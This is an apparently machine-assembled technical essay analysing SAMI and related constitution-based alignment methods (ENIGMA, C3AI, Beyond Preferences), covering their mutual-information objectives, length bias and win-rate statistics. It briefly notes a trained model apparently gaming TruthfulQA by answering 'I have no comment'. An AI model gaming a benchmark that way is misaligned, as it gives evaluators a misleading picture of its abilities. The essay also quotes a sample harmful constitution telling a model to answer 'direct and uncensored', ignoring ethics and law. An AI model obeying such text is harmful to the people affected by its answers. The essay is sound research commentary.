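This calculation doesn't measure the quality of a response or whether it complies with the constitution. In the earlier example with two possible summaries, a model that wrote the short one 90% of the time when asked for brevity and 10% of the time when asked for padding had a mutual information of 0.37 nats. A model with those percentages swapped, which usually padded when asked to be brief, would have the same score, because an observer who knew each model's probabilities could guess the constitution equally well from either model's summary.

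SAMI training makes each sampled response more distinctive of the constitution that produced it, so whether it increases compliance depends on the base model. Training strengthens whatever slight lean the model already has, even if on some queries that lean is away from compliance. The hypothesis of a weak link between constitutions and responses in the base model therefore has to include that the link favours compliance.

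A response can also reveal its constitution by repeating it. Under one dialogue constitution, responses should be "detailed and insightful". Before training, Mistral 7B answered a request for a pumpkin pie recipe with a list of ingredients and six steps. After training, it introduced its answer as "a detailed and insightful recipe" and gave almost the same ingredients and steps. The added phrase is good evidence of what was in the prompt, but it doesn't improve the recipe.

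When the two constitutions differ in an obvious way, a crude signal may be enough to tell which one was in the prompt. One of the later summarization principles asks for pirate language, and its antithesis asks for standard, formal language, so a single "Ahoy" would make the answer almost certain. Once the probability of guessing correctly is close to 1, this half of the objective has almost no further effect on the model, even if the rest of the summary is poor.

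The contrast over constitutions also ignores how likely a response is in absolute terms. Suppose training lowered the log-probability of $y_1$ from −40 to −60 under $c_1$, and from −42 to −70 under $c_2$. The gap would grow from 2 to 10, and the loss would fall almost to zero. But the model would be about 500 million times less likely to write $y_1$ under $c_1$, the constitution that produced it. Training therefore has to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Fränken and colleagues warn that the model can otherwise end up writing gibberish.

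*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024) reports an experiment that fits this reading of the objective. Govande trained Llama 3.1 8B with SAMI on responses written by the tuned version of the same model, then compared it with a baseline that had only been fine-tuned on examples of the desired responses. When GPT-4 judged which responses fit the constitution better, the SAMI model won 58% of comparisons with the baseline. When GPT-4 judged overall quality without seeing any principles, each model won between 49% and 51%. By GPT-4's judgment, SAMI made the responses more faithful to the principles but not better overall. A third model, trained with DPO, did no better on overall quality, so the choice of principles may explain this limit as much as SAMI's objective does.

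Mutual information also doesn't distinguish more important principles from less important ones. In a second experiment, on school mathematics, the principles covered working step by step and writing in LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas. SAMI raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by only 1.1%, compared with 3.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the desired responses. Govande suggests that SAMI gave the two principles equal weight, although only the first matters much for getting the right answer.

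### The contrast over responses

The other half of SAMI's objective fixes the constitution and compares responses. It asks whether $y_j$ is more probable under $c_j$ than the responses that the model wrote under the other constitutions. Averaging the two halves gives the paper's second equation, which training tries to maximise:

$$\mathcal{O}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\pi(y_k \mid x, c_j)} + \log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\pi(y_j \mid x, c_k)}\right)\right]$$

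The first fraction contrasts responses, and the second contrasts constitutions. Fränken and colleagues combine the two, following earlier work on matching images with captions, and say this gives a more stable estimate. In their code, both halves are classification losses on the table of log-probabilities, with the correct answers on the diagonal, where each response is paired with its own constitution.

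The derivation of the new half starts from symmetry. Since mutual information is the same in both directions, the InfoNCE bound should also work with the roles of response and constitution exchanged. This requires the probability of the constitution given the response, which Bayes' rule supplies:

$$p(c_j \mid x, y_k) = \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x, c_j)}{p(y_k \mid x)}\,p(c_j)$$

The factor $p(c_j)$ cancels when the bound compares different responses under the same constitution. The marginal probabilities $p(y_k \mid x)$ don't cancel, because each response has its own. Fränken and colleagues assume that all the sampled responses have the same marginal probability, which removes these terms and leaves the contrast over responses.

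The first version of the paper, from April 2024, did not include this derivation. Its first equation was the contrast over responses, but it cited a bound from Poole and colleagues that corresponds to the contrast over constitutions. Fränken and colleagues posted a second version a month later that gives the correct bound first.

The assumption can be far from true, as the example shows. The marginal log-probability of $y_1$ is the logarithm of the average of $e^{-40}$ and $e^{-42}$, or about −40.6. For $y_2$ it is about −54.4. The first summary is about a million times as likely as the second, although they differ in length by only fourteen tokens. Responses of different lengths almost never have equal marginal probabilities.

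This badly distorts the loss. The contrast over responses compares scores within each row of the table. Under $c_1$, the correct summary $y_1$ scores −40 and $y_2$ scores −55, so the loss is practically zero. Under $c_2$, the correct summary $y_2$ scores −54 and $y_1$ scores −42, so the loss is 12. Yet $y_2$ fits $c_2$ better than it fits $c_1$ (−54 versus −55). The loss is high only because $y_2$ is less likely than $y_1$ under any constitution.

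The average loss is 6, so the estimate is $0.69 - 6 \approx -5.3$ nats. Dividing each probability by the marginal probability of its response, then comparing within rows as before, corrects this. The losses become 0.27 and 0.15, and the estimate becomes 0.48 nats, very close to the 0.47 from the contrast over constitutions.

An estimate of −5.3 is consistent with the theory. Poole and colleagues prove a general bound that holds for any scoring function, as long as the constitution-response pairs are drawn independently of one another. The contrast over responses is therefore a valid lower bound even when the assumption of equal marginals fails. But mutual information is never negative, so a lower bound of −5.3 doesn't narrow down its value.

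### Length, and averaging over tokens

The direction in which the loss pushes the model is a more serious problem for training. The strength of each push depends on how wrong the current guess is. In the example, the contrast over constitutions pushes on the log-probabilities of $y_1$ with a strength of 0.12 and on those of $y_2$ with a strength of 0.27. The contrast over responses pushes with almost no force under $c_1$, but its push under $c_2$ has a strength of nearly 1, which outweighs all the others and makes the long summary more probable and the short one less probable.

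Here the push happens to be in the right direction, because $c_2$ asks for padding. If the model had written the longer summary under $c_1$, the same push would have taught it to write more when asked to be brief. In both cases, the response with the lower total probability gets the strong push, and that response is usually the longer one.

The contrast over constitutions can also favour length, because each token adds evidence about which constitution was used. If every token is on average 0.05 nats more likely under the right constitution than under the wrong one, 40 tokens give a gap of 2 nats and a probability of 0.88 for the correct guess. A response of 80 tokens in the same style gives a gap of 4 nats and a probability of 0.98, so it scores better without following the constitution any more closely.

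A common remedy is to divide each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response. The table then becomes:

| | $y_1$, 40 tokens | $y_2$, 54 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$, brevity | −1.00 | −1.02 |
| $c_2$, padding | −1.05 | −1.00 |

The loss of 12 no longer appears. Both halves of the objective now give an average loss of 0.676, and the pushes are about equally strong everywhere because every comparison is close to 50/50. The largest number in each row and column is on the diagonal.

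Averaging discards most of the evidence that the tokens provide together, so the result no longer measures mutual information between constitutions and whole responses. Subtracting 0.676 from 0.693 leaves 0.017 nats, compared with 0.47 before. The probability of guessing $c_1$ from $y_1$ appears to be 0.51 when it is really 0.88.

It is unclear which version SAMI uses. The published algorithm and equations use the log-probability of the whole response. But when explaining why dialogue responses grew longer during training, Fränken and colleagues mention "a column-normalization on the average sequence length across responses", which they say implicitly rewards longer responses, as DPO does. This suggests some adjustment for length, but they give no formula. Dividing by each response's own length would remove the strong push described above.

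### Starting values above the ceiling

Training used two constitutions per query. The average of the two contrasts cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of constitutions, so the maximum for two is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. Mistral 7B's starting estimates on dialogue are higher, at 1.27 for helpfulness and 1.91 for harmlessness, and it is unclear why.

Part of the explanation is probably that the evaluation used more constitutions than training did. Fränken and colleagues say they measured mutual information with the four dialogue constitutions in their appendix. Four constitutions raise the maximum to 1.39 nats, which is high enough to allow 1.27 but not 1.91.

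Both values would be possible if the unit were bits, since the maximum for four constitutions is 2 bits. But the paper doesn't name a unit, and the published code uses natural logarithms. A value of 1.91 bits would also mean that the base model's responses to harmful queries already identified the constitution almost perfectly, with a typical probability of about 0.94 for the correct one. That would hardly be a weak link, and it would leave little room for the increase that Fränken and colleagues report during training. Alternatively, they may have added the two contrasts instead of averaging them, which would double the maximum.

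The worked example seems to fit best with the contrast over constitutions alone, computed on whole responses. With whole-response log-probabilities, the contrast over responses tends to be strongly negative when lengths differ, so values as high as 1.27 would be surprising if that contrast were included. Per-token averages would make such high values even less likely, because a typical token would have to be several times as probable under the right constitution as under the others. The paper does not confirm which calculation it used, so the reported values are safer to use as a record of change during training than as a measure of how strong the link was at the start.

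### Limits of bounds of this kind

The ceiling becomes more restrictive as the variety of constitutions grows. With 420 equally likely constitutions, the mutual information could reach $\ln 420 \approx 6.0$ nats if every response revealed exactly which two principles were in the prompt and in which form. A comparison between two constitutions can measure at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. Comparing more constitutions at once would raise the ceiling and require finer distinctions from the model, but the number of scores per query grows with the square of the number of constitutions, from four for two constitutions to a hundred for ten.

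Poole and colleagues found that lower bounds on mutual information generally get worse as the true value grows. InfoNCE gives steady estimates, but they have a ceiling that makes them too low. The alternatives have no such ceiling, but their estimates vary widely from sample to sample. Poole and colleagues also propose intermediate bounds that trade off these two problems.

When the conditional probabilities are available, as they are for a language model, they can also be used to compute an upper bound, which leaves the correct constitution out of the average in the denominator. In the example, this gives a gap of 2 nats for $y_1$ and 1 nat for $y_2$, an average of 1.5. Together, the two bounds put the mutual information between 0.47 and 1.5 nats, subject to error from using only two responses. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the only constitutions, the true value can't be above 0.69 nats, so the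 upper bound is loose here.

In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved more generally that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can use $N$ samples to guarantee a lower bound much larger than $\log N$. This limit is less of a problem for SAMI, because it can compute the probability of any response under any constitution instead of inferring it from samples. Methods that must train a network as a critic lack this advantage, and *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) still describes their practical accuracy as unclear.

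*ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, adds a loss like SAMI's to a reinforcement learning method. To track how strongly responses encode a principle, the researchers use separate InfoNCE estimates, one for each direction, without the adjustments made to the training loss. They treat the results as lower-bound evidence that the principles affect the responses. Fränken and colleagues present SAMI's own rising bound only as a "sanity check", since training raises it by design. They rely on GPT-4's comparisons of responses to show whether the model follows its constitution better.

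## Writing the principles and their opposites

In SAMI, a model called the principle writer first drafts the principles. Fränken and colleagues give it a task and two qualities, such as conciseness and comprehensiveness, and ask it to define each quality and write two antitheses to use "as a contrastive prompt". They mention sampling constitutions from several variants of each principle, but their published lists contain only two variants of each, the definition and the antithesis.

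Two principles with two versions each make four constitutions. These are the two most strongly opposed ones for dialogue:

| | Helpful and harmless | Not helpful and not harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First principle | "Address human requests with depth and clarity, ensuring responses are detailed and insightful." | "Address human requests with vague and ambiguous responses." |
| Second principle | If a request is illegal, unethical or potentially harmful, "actively suggest detailed and insightful alternative solutions". | "Address every human request with a direct and uncensored response", ignoring ethics and the law. |

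The other two constitutions take one principle from each column. The harmful constitution partly contradicts itself, since a response can hardly be both vague and direct. Claude Opus wrote each antithesis as the opposite of one principle, and the random sampling includes no check that the principles in a constitution fit together.

### Why the method needs opposites

Suppose two constitutions both required brevity but worded it differently. A model that followed both well would write the same summary under each, so the summary would not show which constitution was in the prompt, and the mutual information between constitution and summary would be zero. Training could raise it only by making the model respond to differences in wording that should not matter. When the constitutions state opposite principles, following each one well requires a different response.

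The constitutions in a pair can share a principle, as they do in four of the six possible pairs of dialogue constitutions. If both require detail and only one requires harmlessness, the model can learn something from a question about picking locks, but very little from a request for a pie recipe. Fränken and colleagues list this kind of dependence as a limitation and say the principle writer must provide enough coverage for the contrasts to work.

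The model that writes the principles also affects the length of the prompt. For summaries, Claude Opus used 36 words to ask for conciseness, while Mistral 7B Instruct used 11. The shorter principles worked about as well in the experiments.

### Obedience to good and bad principles alike

SAMI's objective does not encode which constitution is good, so swapping the columns of the table above would leave the loss unchanged. An uncensored reply under the harmful constitution counts as much in training as a safe alternative under the harmless one. The filter that removed replies beginning with "I'm sorry" may even have strengthened the harmful side, because it would also have removed apologetic refusals the model wrote when told to ignore ethics.

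It is sometimes unclear which version is the good one. One of the later summarization principles is that summaries should use sarcasm to mock the original post, and its antithesis is that they should be "genuine and sincere".

SAMI thus trains a model to follow a harmful constitution as faithfully as a helpful one, so whether the model behaves well depends on the constitution it is given in use. It is less clear how closely the dialogue model learned to follow harmful constitutions, because Fränken and colleagues computed its win rates only with the helpful and harmless constitution in the prompt.

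They acknowledge this risk, and they kept the generated dialogue responses out of their public repository to prevent misuse. They argue that the ability to follow principles is more likely to do good, because developers can use system messages to steer models and make them more robust to misuse. This argument is reasonable where the developer controls the system message, but weaker for a model with public weights, because anyone who runs the model can write the constitution. However, a base model has few safeguards to lose. Even with the harmless constitution in its prompt, the untrained Mistral 7B gave instructions for picking a lock.

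### ENIGMA's test for a set of principles

The method depends on good contrasts, so it would help to measure their quality before training. Seneque and colleagues propose the Sufficiency Index as a score for this. Their positive principles are nine rules from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's editorial policies. They used a language model to generate two sets of nine negative principles.

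The prompt for the first set was just a request for corresponding negatives. Most results reused the original wording and reversed its meaning. For example, "Gather and present news and information with due impartiality" became "Gather and present news and information with clear bias". The prompt for the second set specified little overlap in wording and descriptions of bad procedure instead of simple negation. One result was "Cite anonymous social media posts as sufficient evidence without independent verification."

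The index combines three measurements, which Seneque and colleagues made on 1,000 reasoning problems with reference solutions:

$$\mathrm{SI} = 0.6\,b + 0.3\,m + 0.1\,s$$

Here $b$ is the number of bits per token by which a positive principle in the prompt makes the solution easier to predict. The second term, $m$, is the difference between the positive and negative principles in how strongly the model associates them with the solutions, using scores of the InfoNCE type. The third, $s$, depends on the chance $p$ that a randomly chosen positive principle helps prediction more than a randomly chosen negative one, with $s = 2p - 1$. The published formula standardises the three values before adding them, but the unstandardised values reproduce the reported results. For Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, they are:

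| Negative principles | $b$ | $m$ | $p$ | $s$ | Sufficiency Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple negation | 0.123 | 2.42 | 0.074 | −0.85 | 0.715 |
| Rewritten | 0.123 | 6.44 | 0.272 | −0.46 | 1.959 |

The positive principles are the same in both rows, so the whole increase comes from the new negatives, and nearly all of it from $m$. The positive principles had an association score of 6.39 both times, while the negatives' score fell from 3.97 to about −0.05. Seneque and colleagues attribute the first set's poor result to word overlap and simple negation. If a negative principle repeats most of a positive one, the two prompts are nearly identical, and the model's predictions differ little.

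A high index does not show that the negatives are real opposites, though. A rule about gardening might also score well, because it would share few words with an editorial policy. The values of $p$ are also a bad sign. They were below 0.5 both before and after the rewriting, which means that the negative principles usually helped the model predict the solution more than the positive ones did. The problems have little to do with editorial standards, so perhaps neither kind of principle was relevant to them.

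### How ENIGMA trains a model

ENIGMA starts from the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, so it does not test aligning a base model. For each problem, the model receives one positive principle and writes four responses. The reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response's reward with the average of the four and makes the above-average responses more likely. The main reward is 1 if the response puts its reasoning and answer between the correct tags and 0 otherwise, regardless of their content.

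Once all four responses have the right format, their rewards are equal and GRPO provides no training signal. ENIGMA adds a small reward that is higher when the response makes its own principle easier to pick out from two others. It also adds a SAMI-style loss to the GRPO loss, along with a penalty that keeps the model's internal representations close to their original state.

ENIGMA's SAMI-style loss seems to differ from the original, which compares constitutions for a fixed question. The ENIGMA appendix describes comparing each response with all the prompts in a batch, which contain different questions as well as different principles, though a formula in the main text does keep the question fixed. With different questions in the batch, the model could reduce the loss without using the principle at all, because a response about fractions is easy to match to a question about fractions. One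 reason for the change was that comparing several principles for every question made each training step about ten times as slow as GRPO alone.

Seneque and colleagues trained one model with the high-index set and one with the low-index set. But the two sets have the same positive principles, and the alternatives in the small reward also come from the positive principles. It is unclear where the negatives enter training, so the index may not explain the differences between the two models. For comparison, they also trained a model with the format reward alone and another with random noise in place of the small reward. The scores, in per cent, were:

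| Model | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B before training | 13.62 | 38.07 |
| Format reward only | 14.06 | 36.11 |
| Format reward and random noise | 18.30 | 33.90 |
| ENIGMA, high index | 20.54 | 50.18 |
| ENIGMA, low index | 23.66 | 23.99 |

GPQA is a set of very hard science questions with four options each. Seneque and colleagues report a rise from 13.62% to 20.54%, a gain of 6.92 points, or 50.81% in relative terms. But guessing would score about 25%, so every model in the table did worse than chance. Scores this low may mean that many responses contained no answer the scoring software could read, in which case some of the gain comes from better formatting. Random noise, which carries no information about principles, produced a gain about two-thirds as large. The low-index model had the highest score.

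The results look better on TruthfulQA, where the high-index model gained 12 points and the low-index model's score fell sharply, but part of the gain could be evasion. The test accepts "I have no comment" as a correct answer, and the high-index model gave that answer when asked what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. When it answered without reasoning first, it correctly said the seeds are generally harmless. Seneque and colleagues do not report how often the model declined to comment.

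The reported measurements also suggest that the principles had little effect on the responses. In identifying the right principle among three, the high-index model scored 0.094 nats above chance and the low-index model scored 0.102. Both scores correspond to a typical probability of about 0.37 for the right principle, compared with 0.33 for a guess.

### Which principles match people's choices

Principles can provide clear contrasts and still describe behavior that people don't want. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 185 principles against human preferences. The principles came from Anthropic's constitution, a public consultation, psychological surveys of values and other sources. A language model reworded each one as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". Llama 3 8B then applied every principle to 1,800 conversations from five preference datasets, choosing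 between two responses each time.

On average, the model's choice matched the human choice 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was lowest, at 51.1%, for the principle to avoid building a relationship with the user. In conversations about helpfulness, a very plain principle that asked for "the response that provides the better answer" did best, with 68.5% agreement.

Positively framed principles, which state what a response should do, matched people's choices more often than negatively framed ones, with an odds ratio of 1.27. This means the odds of a match were 27% higher, though Kyrychenko and colleagues interpret it as a 27% higher probability. If a negatively framed principle matched 55% of choices, an odds ratio of 1.27 would put a positively framed one at about 61%. Principles about character traits did slightly worse than principles about behaviour, with an odds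 ratio of 0.95. Both comparisons are between different principles, not two wordings of the same one, so some of the difference may come from content.

The choice of evaluator also matters. On a set of test cases written for particular principles, Llama 3 8B picked the intended response 90.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced the principle with one written for a different question, it still picked that response 77.1% of the time. They attribute this to many of the principles also applying to the other questions. The model may also tend to pick the same response whatever the principle.

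The effect of framing reversed when Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's 58 principles. A judge compared its responses with those of the original model, one principle at a time. The trained model won 62.7% of comparisons on a negatively framed principle about aggression, but 25.7% on a positively framed one about friendly responses. It won 45.5% across all the principles, so by this measure it followed its constitution slightly less well than the original model. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that specific prohibitions are easier for models to follow than abstract ideals. The training data may also have contributed, since it consisted entirely of conversations about harmlessness and could have taught caution at the expense of friendliness.

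A shorter constitution worked about as well. The researchers used a statistical method to remove redundant principles, which left 15 of the 58. The model trained on these 15 scored 67.9% on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The model trained on all 58 scored 58.0%, and the original model scored 44.7%. On a test of misuse, the model trained on 15 principles scored 68.8% and the one trained on all 58 scored 70.0%.

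Kyrychenko and colleagues use human preference data to score principles by their agreement with people's choices. They point out two ways to avoid using this data. A model with a stated objective can make the choices instead of people, or the statistical method can group principles by whether they select the same responses. Their training still uses a model's rankings of responses, unlike SAMI's.

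### Principles from people's reasons

A preference label does not record why someone chose a response. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a nonsense message to a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses asked for clarification, and the annotators preferred the longer one. They wrote that the shorter response seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the message in English. Someone who saw only the label could easily have inferred a principle about detail instead of tone.

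Bell and colleagues based their principles on people's own words, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method, has a language model guess principles from preference labels alone. They took annotators' reasons from HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, and general statements of how AI should behave from PRISM, a survey whose participants wrote them before talking to any models. GPT-4.1 models turned these texts into principles, software grouped similar ones, and GPT-4.1 summarized each group. The final constitution had ten principles, five from each source.

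The general statements matter because people comparing responses seldom mention standards that the models already meet. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons and 11.5% of the PRISM statements. For safety, the figures were 2.5% and 10.7%.

Of 51 people who compared the new constitution with one from the earlier method, 41 preferred the new one for their own use. The new constitution also drew on the PRISM statements, which the old one did not, so this result does not show that reasons are better than labels. All 70 explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, which suggests that much of its advantage came from PRISM. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and showed little preference for either set, though they rated the older method's principles somewhat higher on fairness. People seem to judge a constitution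 by what it covers as a whole.

The choice of constitution also affected the behaviour of trained models. Bell and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on each constitution with a version of Constitutional AI that used a model's critiques and rankings. The two models scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of responses from the model trained on the older constitution and 11% from the model trained on the new one.

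This method depends on human preference data in two places. The HelpSteer2 reasons explain rankings, and Bell and colleagues select among the resulting principles by how well each one predicts those rankings. The PRISM principles need no rankings, because Bell and colleagues favour groups of closely similar statements instead, treating similarity as a rough sign of agreement. Nobody in either dataset voted on the final principles, so the researchers regard the constitution as a candidate that the people it affects should still discuss and ratify.

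## The training loop and what the experiments found

SAMI trains a model in three rounds, using a set of constitutions and a list of queries. In each round, the latest model writes responses, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on them. The final model is only a few updates away from the base model.

### One round of training

Each round processes queries in batches of 128. For each query, the software draws two constitutions at random, and the latest model writes one response under each. Fränken and colleagues illustrate this with a Reddit post about a dog. Under a constitution that asks for a concise and comprehensive summary, the model writes that the dog has eaten the poster's favourite dessert. Under one that asks for a lengthy and comprehensive summary, the model starts by saying that the poster left the dog alone at home and the dog grew very hungry.

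The copy of the base model being trained then scores both responses under both constitutions. The resulting four log-probabilities go into the two contrasts described earlier, over responses and over constitutions. After each batch, the software takes one gradient step, a small adjustment of all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Only the response tokens count towards the loss, so the model doesn't learn to predict the constitution or the query.

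At the end of each round, the trained copy writes the responses for the next round. Training then starts again from the original base model, so only the responses carry over. Fränken and colleagues describe this as a simplified form of expert iteration, in which a model trains on the output of improved versions of itself. They alternate between two halves of the dataset so that no model writes responses to queries it was trained on.

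The loop departs from the theory in two ways. The mutual-information objective assumes that responses are random samples from the model being trained, but in practice the model always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt yields a single response. The responses also come from the previous round's model and stay the same while the weights change. Training therefore increases the contrast between constitutions on existing text, without directly rewarding the model for writing more distinctive responses. For the method to work, that contrast has to carry over to what the model writes next.

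The prompts also shape the model's responses. For summaries, the sample layout in the data-generation prompt ends with an imaginary user who thanks the assistant for following the principles. The prompt also starts each summary with the words "The post", because Fränken and colleagues found that this made the responses more consistent. The fine-tuning prompt omits the layout, so the model has to learn to respond the same way without it, much as in context distillation.

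### Why there are so few steps

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Queries | 256 | 512 | 768 |
| Gradient steps, Llama 3 70B | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Queries | 512 | 1,024 | 1,536 |

Because every round restarts from the base model, the final version of Mistral 7B has had only six gradient steps. The learning rate is also very low, at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Mistral 7B is trained with AdamW, which changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large the gradient is. Six steps therefore move any one weight by about three millionths at most.

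This restraint takes the place of the penalty in RLHF, and it is SAMI's main protection against gibberish. Fränken and colleagues also tried an explicit penalty on divergence from the base model, but it complicated the algorithm and did not help in early tests. Restarting each round from the base model gives some further protection, since drift in the weights can't build up across rounds.

Someone has to choose when to stop training, and the loss is a poor guide because it can keep falling while the model's text gets worse. A number of steps that suits one model may be too many for another. For the experiment with Llama 3 70B, Fränken and colleagues doubled the number of batches because they expected a wider range of principles to prevent overfitting.

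### Dialogue

In the first experiment, Fränken and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the four dialogue constitutions written by Claude Opus. They tested it on 250 queries about helpfulness and 250 about harmlessness, always with the helpful and harmless constitution in the prompt. GPT-4 received the constitution, the query and two responses in random order. It wrote a comparison of up to 100 words and chose the response that better fit the constitution.

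GPT-4 tends to favour long responses, and the model's responses grew longer during training, so the raw win rates are too high. To correct for this, Fränken and colleagues split the responses into those longer than the baseline's and the rest, computed a win rate for each group, and averaged the two. For example, if 200 longer responses win 70% of the time and the other 50 win 40%, the raw win rate is 64% but the corrected one is 55%.

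After three rounds, the corrected win rate against the base model was 66% on helpfulness and 77% on harmlessness. The second baseline was Mistral 7B Instruct, the developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model. Against it, the trained model won 54% on helpfulness and 57% on harmlessness. (The abstract by Fränken and colleagues gives this range as 55% to 57%.)

The conference version of the paper adds a second length correction, based on logistic regression, with results for each round. The win rates in per cent were:

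| Rounds of training | Against base, helpfulness | Against base, harmlessness | Against Instruct, helpfulness | Against Instruct, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (by definition) | 50 (by definition) | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| 1 | 54.2 | 46.7 | 40.3 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 67.5 | 74.8 | 54.1 | 57.8 |

The improvement over the base model is far too large to be chance. So is the rise from about 23% to above 50% against Mistral 7B Instruct, which took only six gradient steps.

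Whether the trained model actually beats Mistral 7B Instruct is much less certain. The standard error of a win rate $p$ over $n$ comparisons is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{250}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 percentage points when $p$ is near 50%. A win rate of 54% is only 1.3 standard errors above chance. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. At 57% the gap is 2.2 standard errors, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The significance tests by Fränken and colleagues agree: the result on harmlessness passes the usual 5% threshold and the result on helpfulness does not.

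Even the harmlessness result may be weaker than it looks. The published confidence intervals treat each corrected win rate as a share of 250 comparisons. But when the win rate is an average of two groups, the smaller group counts as much as the larger one and adds a lot of noise. If the split were 200 to 50, as in the example above, the standard error of a 57% win rate would be about 3.9 points, and the result would no longer be significant. Fränken and colleagues do not report the actual split.

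They conclude that SAMI "aligns models better than instruction tuning", but the comparison is too narrow to support that. The test used one of only four constitutions that the SAMI model had trained on, whereas Mistral 7B Instruct had presumably never seen it. GPT-4 judged only which response fitted that constitution, and no people rated the responses. A fairer conclusion is that on single queries, with a familiar constitution in the prompt, a base model can match its instruction-tuned version after very little training.

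Fränken and colleagues also did not train a control model on the base model's own responses under the good constitution alone, without opposing constitutions. A base model often rambles or repeats itself, and fine-tuning on these cleaner responses might remove much of that. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the link between principles and responses.

### Summaries, with a weak and a strong principle writer

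The second experiment used Reddit posts from TL;DR and asked whether the principle writer has to be a strong model. Mistral 7B Instruct wrote one set of constitutions and Claude Opus wrote the other. Fränken and colleagues trained two base models on each set, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4 compared summaries of 250 posts, written with a constitution that asked for them to be concise and comprehensive. The win rates after three rounds, in per cent, were:

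| Trained model | Principle writer | Against its own base model | Against Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 70.8 | 47.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Claude Opus | 70.0 | 44.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Claude Opus | 61.6 | 68.8 |

All the gaps between the results for the two principle writers are within the margin of error, so a small instruction-tuned model seems able to write principles for a stronger base model, at least when the principles are as simple as "be brief" and "be thorough".

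The trained Mistral 7B did not beat Mistral 7B Instruct on summaries. Its two win rates were slightly, but not significantly, below 50%, and Fränken and colleagues describe the models as being at parity.

Mixtral beat Mistral 7B Instruct after SAMI training, but much of that win comes from Mixtral's size. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters, although it uses only part of them for each token, while Mistral 7B Instruct has about 7 billion. With the constitutions from Claude Opus, Mixtral won 58.0% of comparisons before SAMI training and 68.8% after, a gain of about 11 points. With the other set of constitutions, the published table lists untrained Mixtral's win rate as only 24.8%. This is probably a copying error, because the entry is identical to the one for Mistral 7B and the paper's text describes untrained Mixtral as slightly above chance.

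In their abstract, Fränken and colleagues present the 65% win rate as the result of aligning a strong model using principles written by a weak one. The 62% win rate against Mixtral's own base version is more informative. They don't report a win rate against Mixtral's instruction-tuned version, which would have matched the test on Mistral 7B.

The results from earlier rounds are less orderly. After one round of two gradient steps, using principles from Mistral 7B Instruct, Mistral 7B won only 28.8% of comparisons with its own base version. The next model trained on responses from this worse model and won 64.0%. That would be hard to explain if SAMI worked mainly by imitating good responses. The contrast between the two responses to each post may matter more than their quality, though Fränken and colleagues don't discuss this result.

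More training did not always help either. With principles from Claude Opus, Mistral 7B's win rate against its base version fell from 75.6% after the second round to 70.0% after the third. Its win rate against Mistral 7B Instruct fell from 53.6% to 44.0%. These drops could be partly noise, but they could also be an early sign of overtraining, which a developer without labels or a judge model would have no way to notice.

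Fränken and colleagues did not correct these results for length because the constitution asked for short summaries. With principles from Claude Opus, the summaries became shorter during training, unlike the dialogue responses. The researchers take this as evidence that asking for concision counteracts SAMI's length bias, but this only helps where short responses are wanted. For other tasks, they suggest a length penalty, which they leave to future work.

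### Llama 3 70B and unseen principles

A model could learn the wording of just four constitutions, so the third experiment used twenty summarization principles and a larger model, Llama 3 70B. Claude Opus wrote all twenty principles and their antitheses. Training used fifteen of them, including pirate language, emojis and scientific precision. The other five were for satirical, philosophical, motivational, analytical or sarcastic summaries, and appeared only in the test.

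Since the constitutions included antitheses, the win rates measure how well the model follows a wide range of instructions, including some that nobody would want, such as a request to be superficial. In one variant, the model first reasoned about how to apply the principles and then wrote the summary. Fränken and colleagues had found in early tests that this made it pay closer attention to the constitution. The win rates against the base model, in per cent, were:

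| Rounds of training | Trained principles | Held-out principles | Trained, with reasoning | Held-out, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 63.0 | 67.6 | 56.2 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.6 | 71.6 |
| 3 | 60.2 | 63.4 | 68.8 | 67.0 |

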